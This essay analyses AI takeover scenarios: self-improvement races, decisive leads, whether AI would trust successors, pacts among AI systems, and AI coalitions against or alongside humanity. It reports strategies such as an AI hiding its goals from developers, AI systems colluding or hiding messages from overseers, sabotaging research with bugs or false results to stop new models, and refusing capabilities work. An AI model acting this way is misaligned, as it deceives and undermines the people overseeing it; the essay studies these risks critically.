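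A system could also cross that threshold by getting more hardware. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned changes. If it took over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rented many more, it could make those changes much sooner, and each later improvement would run on all the new machines. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could calculate how fast this would go, and predicted only that it would be fast.

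Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly over whether improvements would stay with the system that made them. Yudkowsky expected them to, because AI programs in 2008 had very different designs. He thought a system could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to a system built another way. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then settle on common standards, which make sharing easier. In that case, the whole AI industry might grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead.

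Hanson thought the dispute came down to how powerful new designs could be and how quickly one project could find them. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, which he considered nowhere near enough to take over the world. He had seen no sign of so many powerful insights to be found in AI research, where most new designs rearranged old ones.

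A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, scores the side predictions both made. Yudkowsky did better on two of them. AI arrived well before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer, although Hanson had thought brain copying slightly more likely to come first, and a project to enter common-sense facts by hand led nowhere. Hanson did better on the predictions most relevant to whether a system could grow alone. AI designs have largely converged on one kind of neural network, an improvement to it helps many different systems, and progress has depended heavily on computing power.

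These results weaken the case that a system could race ahead in secret, because a system that needs a lot more hardware has to get it from somebody, and others may notice. They don't settle the main question, though, because in the cases the review describes, people shared their improvements, often by publishing them. A system that kept its own discoveries private while reading everyone else's would be in a much better position.

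### Expecting a contest can cause one

Hanson also objected to describing AI as a winner-take-all race. Any new technology can look like a war if people believe that the other side wants total victory. They will then refuse to share anything, which gives the other side reason to do the same. Hanson called such a war "a self-fulfilling prophecy" and said it needn't involve any fighting at first, because sometimes the best strategy is to grow internally and use force only at the end, as an agent growing alone would.

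Yudkowsky replied that people can bring about the contest by expecting it in only one of three cases. If progress is smooth enough, nobody can dominate even if everyone hoards their discoveries. If it is steeper, one party will dominate unless they share, so expecting a contest can cause one. If it has sudden jumps, one party may be able to dominate even after years of sharing. Yudkowsky thought AI belonged in this third case.

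Suppose A and B each get 5 if they share their research and an average of 3 if both hoard it. If only one hoards, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each agent does best to share if it thinks the other is at least 75% likely to share, and otherwise does best to hoard. So two agents with the same goals and abilities could end up either sharing or hoarding, depending on what they expected. But if a lone hoarder got 10 instead of 4, each agent would hoard whatever it expected the other to do.

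For a system that already had a decisive lead, Yudkowsky put the payoffs at 10 for trading with everyone else and 1,000 for taking over. Such a system would take over unless its goals opposed this or it had already agreed to a binding treaty. Before it had that lead, it would give up trading for any chance of takeover above 1%, if its utility were proportional to these payoffs and failure would leave it with nothing. But the figures are illustrative, and an agent nearly satisfied by a small share might value the two outcomes at 980 and 1,000.

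Hanson accepted that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight instead of trading. He wanted a reason to think that AI was more winner-take-all than any earlier technology, but didn't find one in the debate. I think Yudkowsky was right that beliefs alone can't make a technology winner-take-all, but I also agree with Hanson that the claim about AI needed more evidence.

### How much of a head start is enough?

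In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether one project gets a decisive lead depends on how far ahead it is and how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it (summarised in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, 2014). In Bostrom's historical examples, leading technology projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the transition took a few weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else began.

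Even a close follower could be much weaker. If capability doubled every week, a project five weeks behind would always have one thirty-second of the leader's capability. Bostrom also thought that an AI with a decisive lead would be more likely to use it than a group of people would. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), lists some of the restraints on people that Bostrom had in mind, including uncertainty, trouble coordinating, and gaining little from further progress once their goals are mostly met. This last restraint could also apply to an AI if its utility levelled off in the same way.

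The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued, in a reply that Grace published with the summary, that new technologies normally spread. A small group with a technical advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, and usually earns more by selling its technology than by hiding it. Even in wartime, allies share technology until only a handful of factions are left. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought was conceivable but unlikely.

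A system might improve itself instead of sharing power because a project can get ahead without outproducing the rest of the world. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes projects that can each use their own private discoveries and everything anyone has published. Suppose a leader makes 12 useful discoveries a month and each of four rivals makes 10, with no duplication.

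| Who shares | Leader can use | Each rival can use |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone publishes | 52 | 52 |
| The rivals publish, the leader doesn't | 52 | 40 |
| The rivals share only with each other | 12 | 40 |

In the second row, the leader gains 12 discoveries a month on every rival, although the rivals together make more than three times as many discoveries as it does. The third row shows how a coalition could reverse this by shutting the leader out. Kokotajlo thinks this would be difficult, because AI research depends more than trade does on a few talented people talking face to face. A coalition that managed it could also be seen as one big project, which might then gain a decisive lead over everyone outside it.

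Kokotajlo estimates how long a lead one power would need to conquer the world by comparing military forces from different periods. New kinds of warship made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and Germany's forces of 1939 could have caused havoc in the world of 1910. Kokotajlo concludes that a lead of about thirty years would have been enough for a great power. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about four months to three years would give the same advantage. Kokotajlo puts the chance that one project could get that far ahead in such a future at 30% or more.

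This is an argument by analogy, and its conclusion is sensitive to the numbers. In Kokotajlo's own scenario, leaks and spying cut the leader's lead to six months. At the speeds given, six months would be worth between 5 and 50 years of progress at the old rate. The scenario gives 15 to 150 years, which doesn't match those speeds. A six-month lead would be worth thirty years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as before.

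A lead also has to last long enough for its owner to use it. Wu points out that resisting usually takes less time than conquering, so rivals may be able to defend themselves with a technology they have just begun to master. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein present a simple model of this race in *The Polarity Problem*. The first powerful system starts to plan an attack as soon as it can. The second appears after some lag and starts to prepare a defence. The result is a single power if the attack takes less time than the lag and the defence combined, and several powers otherwise.

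For example, suppose an attack takes six weeks to prepare and a defence takes four. If the second system is three weeks behind the first, its defence will be ready after seven weeks, which is too late. If it could halve its preparation time by pooling its work with another threatened system, it would be ready after five. The time each system takes to become powerful doesn't affect this result, provided it is the same for both. So even if AI develops slowly, one system could still become dominant if the gap between the first two were long enough.

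Nobody knows how long the lag, an attack or a defence would last, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. A single power is almost certain if the lag is about 60 days, an attack takes about 6 days and a defence takes about 3. The chance falls to about 0.3% if the lag is about 15 days and an attack takes about 30, with the same time for defence. They lean towards the conditions that favour a single power, partly because computer attacks seem easier than defence when neither side has invested much. For example, if a program has ten flaws and each side finds one at random, there is a 90% chance that the attacker's flaw is still open. But a defender that can find and fix all ten is safe however hard the attacker looks, so heavy investment may favour defence.

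The model does not allow for deals, because the first system always attacks. It shows when an attack would succeed, but not whether an agent would prefer attacking to a secure share of power.

### The leading developers in late 2026

The leading developers are close in capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and the best models that anyone can download, which are Chinese, are some months behind. The real gaps are harder to judge because the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. Kokotajlo estimates that a three-month lead would be decisive only if progress were about 120 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

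AI already contributes to its own improvement by writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research. That is good evidence that it helps, but the share of the work it does doesn't determine how much faster research goes overall. Suppose AI made 80% of the work of research ten times as fast and left the rest unchanged. Research as a whole would go about 3.6 times as fast, and most of the remaining time would be spent on the part that AI hadn't sped up. Even if that 80% took no time, research could go only five times as fast.

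A speed-up can widen a lead even if every developer gets it. If all of them worked 3.6 times as fast and the follower stayed three months behind the leader, the gap would equal almost eleven months of research at the old pace. So a close race today is weak evidence that the race will stay close.

A developer's lead is also different from a lead held by an AI system acting for itself. Grace notes that an AI could be more capable than all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different people might control different copies and use them for different ends. The research that AI now does for its developers mostly serves goals that people have set, on computers that people own. To grow alone as in the four-agent example, a system would need goals of its own and enough control over its training or hardware to pursue them. It would first have to hide this from its developer,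 which has far better access to it than any rival AI does. If it succeeded, it would start with whatever lead the developer had built up.

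## Would a system trust its own improved successor?

Self-improvement doesn't help an agent if the improved version has a different goal. The earlier example of a race between four agents left out this risk. If its rivals didn't grow, the strongest agent had an 81% chance of outgrowing them without being discovered, and a linear agent would try if its chance of success was above 45%. But if there is only a 50% chance that the improved agent will keep the original's goal, the overall chance of success falls to just over 40%, and a linear agent should take the deal instead.

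Many writers expect capable systems to improve themselves. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues the opposite. People worry about highly capable AI because it could have almost any goal, most goals give it reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, and nobody knows how to reliably align it with the goals its maker intends. These reasons apply whether or not the maker is human, so a system that builds a more capable successor should have the same worries.

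### How a copied goal creates a competitor

Salib imagines a system that makes paper clips and builds a more capable system to collect steel. The steel collector starts to dismantle the computers its maker runs on, and when the maker tries to intervene, the steel collector destroys it.

Whether the original system can trust a successor with a copy of its goal depends on what that goal counts. Suppose there is enough steel for the original to make 1,000 clips, and the successor can make 2,000 from the same amount.

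| What happens | Original makes | Successor makes | Original's score if all clips count | Original's score if only its own count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No successor | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| They split the steel | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| The successor takes all the steel | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

If the original system's goal is for the world to contain more clips, it does best by letting the successor take everything. That is the worst outcome if its goal is to make clips itself, because the successor's copied goal is for the successor to make them, and the two compete for steel. Salib expects this second kind of goal to be common, because training has to reward a system for what it does. A system rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a clip would learn very little.

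The original could go further and share its objective function, the formula that scores behaviour in training, with its successor. Both could run on the same hardware and receive the same score from a single stored copy of the formula. Or the original could retrain itself, so only one system ever exists.

Salib thinks this would fail too, because a system may not care about the formula that trained it. In one experiment Salib cites, researchers rewarded a system for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key let the system open more chests. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to value something that was only correlated with the reward, an error known as goal misgeneralisation.

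The clip maker might likewise have learned to value bending metal into clip shapes. Its successor, trained on the same formula, might find that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. The successor does better by the formula, but it will divert metal from the only activity the original values. The original can't copy its goal into the successor because nobody can yet read a goal out of a neural network. The same limitation is an obstacle to merging.

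### Can a system check its successor?

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, finds "no deep difference" between an agent building a successor with its goals and keeping its own goals stable while changing itself. Either way, the agent has to trust a future reasoner whose actions it can't predict, since an agent that could predict every move wouldn't need a smarter successor.

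Requiring strict proof does little to help a system trust its successor. Suppose a system acts only when it can prove that an action serves its goal, and its successor will work the same way. To trust the successor, the original must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If they use the same proof system, the original must prove this about its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate, a system that could do this could prove every statement, including false ones, so its proofs would be worthless. According to *Embedded Agency*, agents that instead trust their future selves without any reason may put off a task forever because they can always do it later.

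Testing also has limits. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof uses a candidate program that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected, so the check is wrong either way.

These results limit a system less than they seem to. It could rely on strong evidence instead of proof, as people do. It could also use a check that sometimes rejects a real improvement, which would slow it down but keep it safe. The theorem covers all possible programs, and a system has no reason to build the perverse one used in the proof. However, training could produce a successor that behaves well only when tested.

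### Why the order of three abilities matters

Salib accepts that some systems would improve themselves. Whether a system does so depends on when it gains each of three abilities: to improve itself, to see that an improved system might be a threat, and to align that system with its own goals.

| Order in which the abilities arise | What Salib expects the system to do |
|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improve for a while, then pause until it can align a successor |
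| Improve, align, see the risk | Improve without pausing |
| See the risk, improve, align | Wait until it can align a successor |
| See the risk, align, improve | Wait until it can do both |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improve as soon as it can |

In the table, a system deliberately holds back only while it can improve itself, sees the danger and can't yet align the result. This happens only if alignment is the last of the three abilities to develop. Salib rates "see the risk, align, improve" as much less dangerous than the orders in which alignment comes first. That is hard to justify, because in all of these orders the system has nothing to fear from a successor by the time it can build one.

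Salib thinks AI systems will most likely learn to recognize the risk of self-improvement first, then to improve themselves, and then to align the improved versions. To recognize the risk, a system needs to know that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs to be able to do advanced AI research. Alignment should be harder still, because most ways of building a more capable system would give it the wrong goals. Similarly, most people can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment.

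The weakest step is the claim that a system must see the risk before it can improve itself. A system could try thousands of changes and keep whatever raised its test scores, without recognizing that its goals were at risk. Salib replies that lucky accidents would be less reliable than directed research, and that a system would still stop once it understood the danger. But it might stop very late. If its capability doubled every month and it took six months to see the risk, it would by then be 64 times as capable as when it started.

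### Would a pact against self-improvement hold?

Even if every system would prefer that nobody built a successor, each might build one for fear that another would do so first. Salib argues that AI systems could avoid this trap more easily than people can. They might be able to read each other's code, or predict each other because they are copies. There might also be only three, five or seven of them at first, compared with several dozen human research groups around the world.

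Whether two AI systems could keep a pact not to build successors depends partly on how much each would trust its own successor. Suppose systems A and B get 5 each if neither builds one and 2 each if both do. If only one builds a successor, the other gets nothing, and the builder gets 10 if its successor is loyal and nothing if it isn't.

If a successor has a 60% chance of being loyal, building alone is worth 6 on average, so each agent builds regardless of what the other does. If the chance is 30%, building alone is worth only 3, and each agent prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In that case, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do the same. Game theorists call this second situation a stag hunt. Salib suggests that AI development may be a stag hunt, which would make cooperation easier than in a prisoner's dilemma but not automatic.

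One defector is enough to break the pact, so every extra member makes it more fragile, as Drexler points out about secret plans. A system might defect because it wrongly concludes that its successor would be loyal. If each system independently has a 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is 34% among four systems and 88% among twenty. The successor would then come from the system with the worst judgement, or from one that didn't care what its successor wanted.

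The others could still save the pact if they noticed what the defector was doing and stopped it in time. They would have good reason to stop it, since its successor would threaten them all.

The pact would also have to cover systems that don't exist yet. Salib points out that people would probably keep building new ones, and that existing systems might try to prevent this by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or producing false results. The existing systems would have an extra motive, because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

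In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim instead proposes that AI systems openly refuse such work, and suggests that their abilities and incentives to coordinate may differ from people's. A reader objected that if alignment is only just beyond human ability, a slightly smarter machine might solve it, and the refusal would then end.

### Gans's model of a power-seeking assistant

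The economist Joshua Gans had already reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). In his model, a "jungle economy", a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one without losing anything. A paperclip-making AI starts with no strength but can use resources to gain some.

The AI will keep gaining strength as long as each addition brings in more resources than it uses. Suppose people hold 10 units of resources, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest, and the AI takes from the weakest first. If becoming stronger than a fraction y of them uses 4y² units, the AI nets 10y − 4y². This is highest when y is 1, so the AI takes all 10 units and has 6 left after spending 4 on strength. If it has to use 10y² units instead, it stops at half of the people, takes 5 units and keeps 2.5.

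Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that only an AI specialised in gaining power can gain it. Such a specialist would be stronger than the AI that switched it on and would take that AI's resources too. The clip maker would end up with no clips, so it never switches the specialist on. It does switch on research AIs, because they have no power of their own and it can withhold resources from them. The research AIs won't switch on a power-seeker either, for the same reason. All of these systems therefore have to trade for resources.

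The clip maker could tell the specialist to hand over what it seized and then shut down, but Gans doubts this would work. The specialist could never be certain that it had finished the job, and shutting down is irreversible, so it would have reason to keep running and accumulating power in case it needed more.

The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. If an AI could make itself stronger while keeping its goals, the earlier version of the model would apply, and the AI might take everything. Gans says that the paper can't settle whether this is possible, and repeats the warning in *AI and the paperclip problem*, a shorter account for the economics site VoxEU. Gans adds there that the greater danger may be a person who deliberately builds an AI to acquire power.

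The model also rules out coalitions, which matters a great deal for the four systems that share the data centres. An agent that can gain strength by finding allies doesn't need a power-seeking successor. Its allies might betray it, but it would know roughly how strong they were, and other agents could help restrain them. There might be nobody who could restrain a successor stronger than all of them. An agent that distrusts its own successor should therefore be more willing to share power.

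### Safer ways to improve

An AI system might find it easier to pass its goals to a successor than people find it to give their goals to AI. It could run thousands of experiments on copies of itself. If its goal were simple, that goal might also be easier to specify than the things people care about. A successor trained in much the same way might have similar goals without any special effort.

*Making deals with early schemers*, an essay on systems that secretly pursue their own goals, takes this last possibility seriously but notes that it fails if the system's preferences are about itself. It also raises the question of why a misaligned AI should be able to align its successor when the laboratory that built it failed to align it. A more capable system might succeed where the laboratory failed, but Salib's argument requires only a period in which the system can't yet align its successor.

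A system could improve itself in some ways without changing its goals much. It could run on faster processors, build narrow tools, or make temporary copies that it deletes after each task. Salib concedes that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but points out that building something like a chip factory would be hard to hide. Very large increases in speed might also change a system's priorities, since a mind that ran thousands of times faster would find the physical world very slow. Copies could become rivals if each wanted to do the work itself.

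A system could also improve its successors in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that systems about as capable as people might first build a slightly more capable successor that they could still trust, then repeat the process with much the same methods. But small errors can accumulate. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, a hundred steps have only a 37% chance of preserving it. Frequent tests may not catch the drift. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the score on a limited test rises every time while true performance falls.

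But an agent may not need a hundred steps. In the earlier race, the strongest agent could outgrow the other three in two monthly steps if they did not grow. If each step had a 99% chance of preserving its goal, it would have a 98% chance of keeping that goal through both. Salib's argument is strongest against a leap to vastly superhuman ability and much weaker against the modest growth that could upset a balance among rough equals.

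### When a risky successor is still worth building

Some systems might not mind being replaced. *Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that developers should build AI that does not value its own continued existence. Salib notes that an original might gladly accept replacement by a successor that perfectly shared its priorities. In the steel example, a system that only wants more clips should be happy to give way to a better clip maker. It would still object to a successor that made something else, so indifference to survival is not enough to make a system accept a successor with a different goal.

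Fear of rivals is a more serious problem for Salib's argument. Suppose a linear agent has a quarter of the resources under a deal, but thinks there is a chance h that a rival will build a successor first and leave it with nothing. Holding back is worth 0.25 × (1 − h). If the agent could certainly take everything by building its own successor first, it should do so whenever the chance that the successor will be loyal is higher than this value. With no threat from rivals, the threshold is 25%. If h is 90%, it falls to 2.5%. For the square-root agent, it falls from 50% to 5%.

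An agent can be cautious about self-improvement if it is secure in a coalition, but not if it thinks it might be left out. A pact that excluded one capable system would give that system the strongest reason to undermine it.

### Has progress reached a plateau?

Salib predicted that progress should pause when AI systems reach roughly the level of an average person, "at least if AIs have their way", because they would understand the danger of a successor but be unable to align one. That prediction can now be compared with events. Salib wrote the first version of the argument in May 2023, when GPT-4 could explain the risk but wasn't very good at AI research.

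AI progress showed no sign of a plateau by late 2026. AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their abilities were still uneven, so it is debatable whether they had passed an average person at every kind of mental work, but in many areas they had gone well beyond that level.

The three abilities seem to be arriving in the order Salib expected. Models could describe the risk before they could do much research, they now do a growing share of the leading developers' research, and reliable alignment is still unsolved. On Salib's account, this is when a system with goals of its own should start to hold back from building improved successors.

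But these systems' research still mostly serves goals that people have set. The lack of a plateau therefore shows that AI systems haven't stopped the research, but it is little evidence of whether they would choose to continue it. Current systems may not have goals stable enough to worry about losing. Or they may have such goals but no way to act on them, or they may trust their successors more than Salib expected.

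A better test would give a system a real choice about whether to improve itself, and a goal it stood to lose. Even a clear refusal would be hard to interpret, because models learn from human writing full of warnings about runaway AI. A model might refuse because it had worked out that its successor was a threat, or because it was imitating well-behaved AIs in the stories it was trained on.

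## Where would humans stand among AI coalitions?

The four systems in the opening case have been dividing data centres and power plants that people built, own and keep running. People could join that bargain as another party, or be part of what the systems divide. Almost everything written on this question is argument, and much of it is about AI far more capable than any person.

### Why AI systems might side with each other

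The best-known case for pessimism is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 34, Yudkowsky imagines humanity alongside twenty superintelligences with different goals. He thinks the superintelligences would naturally cooperate with each other and not with humanity, because they can reason about each other's code and so tell which promises to trust. People can't do this reliably, so they can't take part.

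Point 35 is about plans to play AI systems off against each other. Suppose one system secretly wants to fill the world with staples and another with paper clips. The staple system designs some tiny machines, and people ask the paper-clip system to check the design for tricks. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the design through. The designer wouldn't need to know what the checker wants, but the checker would have to verify the commitment, which Yudkowsky thinks takes more than human intelligence. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in the design, and the checker can see that this successor would divide the universe between the two systems.

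Suppose people promise the checker a hundredth of all resources for reporting the trick. Half the universe is worth fifty times as much to a checker that values resources linearly, so it would stay silent if it thought the plot had more than a 2% chance of working. But a checker that would be nearly satisfied with a hundredth would report the trick unless the plot was almost certain to succeed. Yudkowsky's example therefore depends on what the systems want as well as on whether they can verify commitments.

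A less exotic version of the argument requires only that AI systems talk to each other faster and more often than they talk to people. Rival colonial powers have exploited the same population while hating each other, and so have oligarchs within one country. They didn't need loyalty, because they negotiated with each other constantly and the people they exploited rarely took part. A tribe might secretly offer to help one coloniser against another. But the two colonisers will meet many times before the tribe meets either again, and the first may hint at the offer to gain some small advantage. The second can then make the first a better offer.

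In the three-player majority game, an excluded agent can always tempt one of the others back if it replies in time. Suppose humanity and two AI systems, A and B, are equally powerful, and people offer A 0.6 of the prize. B learns of this and offers A 0.7 an hour later. People would be willing to offer 0.8, but if A and B complete their deal before people next meet, people get nothing. A standing offer, such as a law that rewards any system for keeping the peace, would avoid some of this delay, though B could still study the offer and beat it.

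Some people hope that AI systems will respect human property because they will need property rights among themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that they could respect each other's property and ignore ours. An AI that stole from people might not get a reputation as a thief, just as nobody distrusts a farmer for taking a hen's eggs. The companion also imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and argues that the mice wouldn't stay in charge, even if nobody could say exactly how the arrangement would end.

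*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from the same companion, compares human overseers to children who govern a city of feuding sociopaths and pay informers from a treasure chest. The payments work until the sociopaths can take the chest. The AIs would be most tempted to collude when people were about to use the AIs' work to build a superintelligence that shared human goals, since they might never get another chance.

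These comparisons are persuasive only if the gap in ability is enormous. Mice can't sign contracts, shut down a city's power supply or notice a plot. The comparisons don't show how soon such a gap would open, or what AI systems would do before then.

### Conquerors who fought each other

AI systems might be able to defeat humanity even while fighting among themselves. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) gives examples from the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and no permission. The Spanish governor sent a force twice that size to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his own army. Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and fought a civil war against fellow Spaniards before the conquest was complete. Afonso seized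 ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal while rivals at home worked to get him demoted.

Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited these divisions the way the invaders exploited divisions among the locals, and suggests it was partly because the invaders had more experience of conquest, but mostly because they were "presumably" united in the ways that mattered. The second reason comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain. The Spanish also served the same king, while AI systems with incompatible goals might share nothing comparable.

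The conquest of Mexico may be a better warning about joining the wrong coalition. For the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Many had joined because they resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. Agent 5 would face the same danger if it helped Agent 10 eliminate the other two.

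Humanity might split in a similar way. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge. We can't infer how likely this is from the three conquests. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, calls them suggestive at most, and because all three succeeded, we can't use them to estimate how often divided invaders fail. Disease and civil war also helped the Spanish, though not Afonso.

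### Why an AI system might want humans on its side

An AI system may have more to fear from other AI systems than from people. If it joined them in defeating humanity, it would be left with partners that think as fast as it does and have just shown they will turn on someone weaker. It would also have to keep the power on and replace broken machines without human workers.

The model of self-enforcing coalitions shows when this fear could protect people. Suppose three AI systems have powers of 5, 6 and 7, and humanity acts as a single agent with a power of 4. The total is 22, so a coalition needs more than 11 to win. The three AI systems could eliminate humanity and then live safely with each other, because none of them has more than half of their combined power. But the two weaker AI systems would do better to join humanity against the strongest. That coalition is also self-enforcing, and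 because members split the prize in proportion to their power, each of the two would get a larger share. The system with a power of 5 would get 33% instead of 28%, and the system with a power of 6 would get 40% instead of 33%.

If humanity's power is only 0.5, Agent 5 can't risk this alliance. Once Agent 7 was gone, Agent 6 would be stronger than Agent 5 and humanity combined, and could take everything. The three AI systems would stay together and eliminate humanity. In this example, people are useful as protection only if their power is at least 1, which is the gap between the two weaker AI systems. So people could be much weaker than any of the AI systems and still be valuable partners, as long as the AI systems were not too unequal in power.

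This result depends on humanity acting as one agent, which it rarely does, and on the AI systems being unable to merge. If Agents 5 and 6 could safely merge, neither would need human protection from the other.

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future*, proposes building a society around this kind of balance. The book's model is the US Constitution, which gives officials limited powers and sets institutions against each other so that none can dominate. If every AI system is a small player among many with different goals, each has an interest in keeping the rules that let it benefit from the others' work. The chapter argues that this would be safer than trying to build one all-powerful AI with the right values. Even a credible rumour that someone was about to build such an AI could lead a nuclear-armed rival to strike first.

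The blog Bayesian Investor objects that the US Constitution works only because politicians have limited ability to collude, and AI systems will probably have better tools for cooperation. They might send each other whole concepts instead of words, or settle negotiations in seconds that would take people days. Checks and balances might then work well among AI systems but leave people facing what amounts to an unchecked government. *Gaming the Future* acknowledges part of this problem, describing an experiment in which one AI hid insider information about a company in a remark about the weather and another AI understood it.

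Even so, weaker groups sometimes do well. Bayesian Investor notes that people give cats food and medical care, although they also cooperate to sterilise them, and cats have no say. The Amish, a religious community in North America, are a more encouraging example because they have something to offer and others believe their promises. They pay lower medical fees because they can credibly promise not to sue. But their position is fairly precarious, since Amish communities in Europe failed to preserve their way of life.

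### Could trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people should let advanced AI systems own property, make enforceable contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. Their argument is based on human safety and does not depend on whether AI systems can suffer.

Their model starts with a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs. Each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Threatening to punish an AI for attacking does little to deter it if it already expects its developer to switch it off or change its goals. A legal right not to be switched off is also weak protection. It benefits AIs only at people's expense, so people would have reason to take it away later.

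Trade is different because both sides gain. In the model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the two can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has more than the 5,000 it could have got from a successful surprise attack. This would give people a reason to keep honouring the AIs' rights and the AIs a reason not to attack people.

Salib and Goldstein leave out the chance that trade will end, and suggest that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But no number of exchanges is enough if trade is too likely to end. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance after each exchange that trade ends for good, perhaps because a new government cancels the AIs' rights. Trade is then worth an average of 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Trade is worth more only if that chance is below 0.06%.

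Even if trade is worth more, each side should choose it only if it is confident enough that the other will too. With the payoffs above, if trade is worth 6,000 in total, a side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein recognise that this is a stag hunt, and think that granting legal rights would help by showing that people intend to cooperate.

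The more serious problem is that their model treats all AIs as one player. In it, an attack ends the game, so the AIs lose all future gains from trade. But several AI systems could attack humanity together and keep trading with each other, losing only the gains that people add. If those gains were 0.3 per exchange instead of 3, it would take about 16,700 exchanges with people to match the value of the attack.

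There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither group could do all of the other's work, and one of the main disputes is whether that would be true of people and AI.

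### How much would humans add?

People could stay useful even if AI were better than them at everything. Suppose an AI could repair a server using an hour of chip time that would otherwise be worth 100 to its main goal. A person would take ten hours, use no AI chips, and accept a payment that costs the AI 20. The AI would gain 80 by hiring the slower person. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI that got better at its main goal would value its chip time more, so it would gain more from hiring people.

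But this works only if people don't use up the resource that the AI is short of. If the AI is short of energy, and a person needs more energy for the repair than a robot does, hiring the person makes the shortage worse. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. They hope a more capable AI would remove this conflict by finding new sources of energy. But an AI that is short of chips could create a similar conflict if it made more chips with land and power that now support people.

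People can also make conquest less worthwhile. In the table below, a coalition of AI systems has 70 units of resources and people have 30. The AI systems would certainly win a conflict, but the fighting would destroy some of these resources. Cooperation would increase the total.

| How useful and dangerous people are | Added by cooperation | Destroyed by conflict | AI systems get from conquest | Most that people could keep |
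|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very | 50 | 40 | 60 | 90 of 150 |
| Moderately | 20 | 10 | 90 | 30 of 120 |
| Barely | 2 | 1 | 99 | 3 of 102 |

The most that people could keep is the value they add plus whatever a conflict would destroy. As in the earlier bargaining examples, what they own at the start makes no difference. Human control of the world's resources and institutions therefore gives people a strong position only if AI systems would have trouble taking them or running them without people. People might get far less than this maximum, since the minimum is nothing if they are certain to lose a conflict.

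People could try to stay higher in the table. Salib and Goldstein suggest developing work skills that complement AI and preparing ways to leave an attacker worse off. Even an unreliable off-switch could help. If it had a 30% chance of stopping an attack that would otherwise succeed 90% of the time, the attack's chance of success would fall to 63%. People could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI took over. This might hurt AI much more than it hurt people, but it would be dangerous if it went off by mistake.

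### Who could check and enforce a promise?

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for AI systems that can read each other's minds, which today's neural networks can't reliably do. Bayesian Investor thinks AI systems at roughly human level are unlikely to cooperate in the way Yudkowsky describes. Until AI systems can read each other's minds, an AI may find another AI's promise no easier to trust than a person's, and it could at least look up how people have treated past partners.

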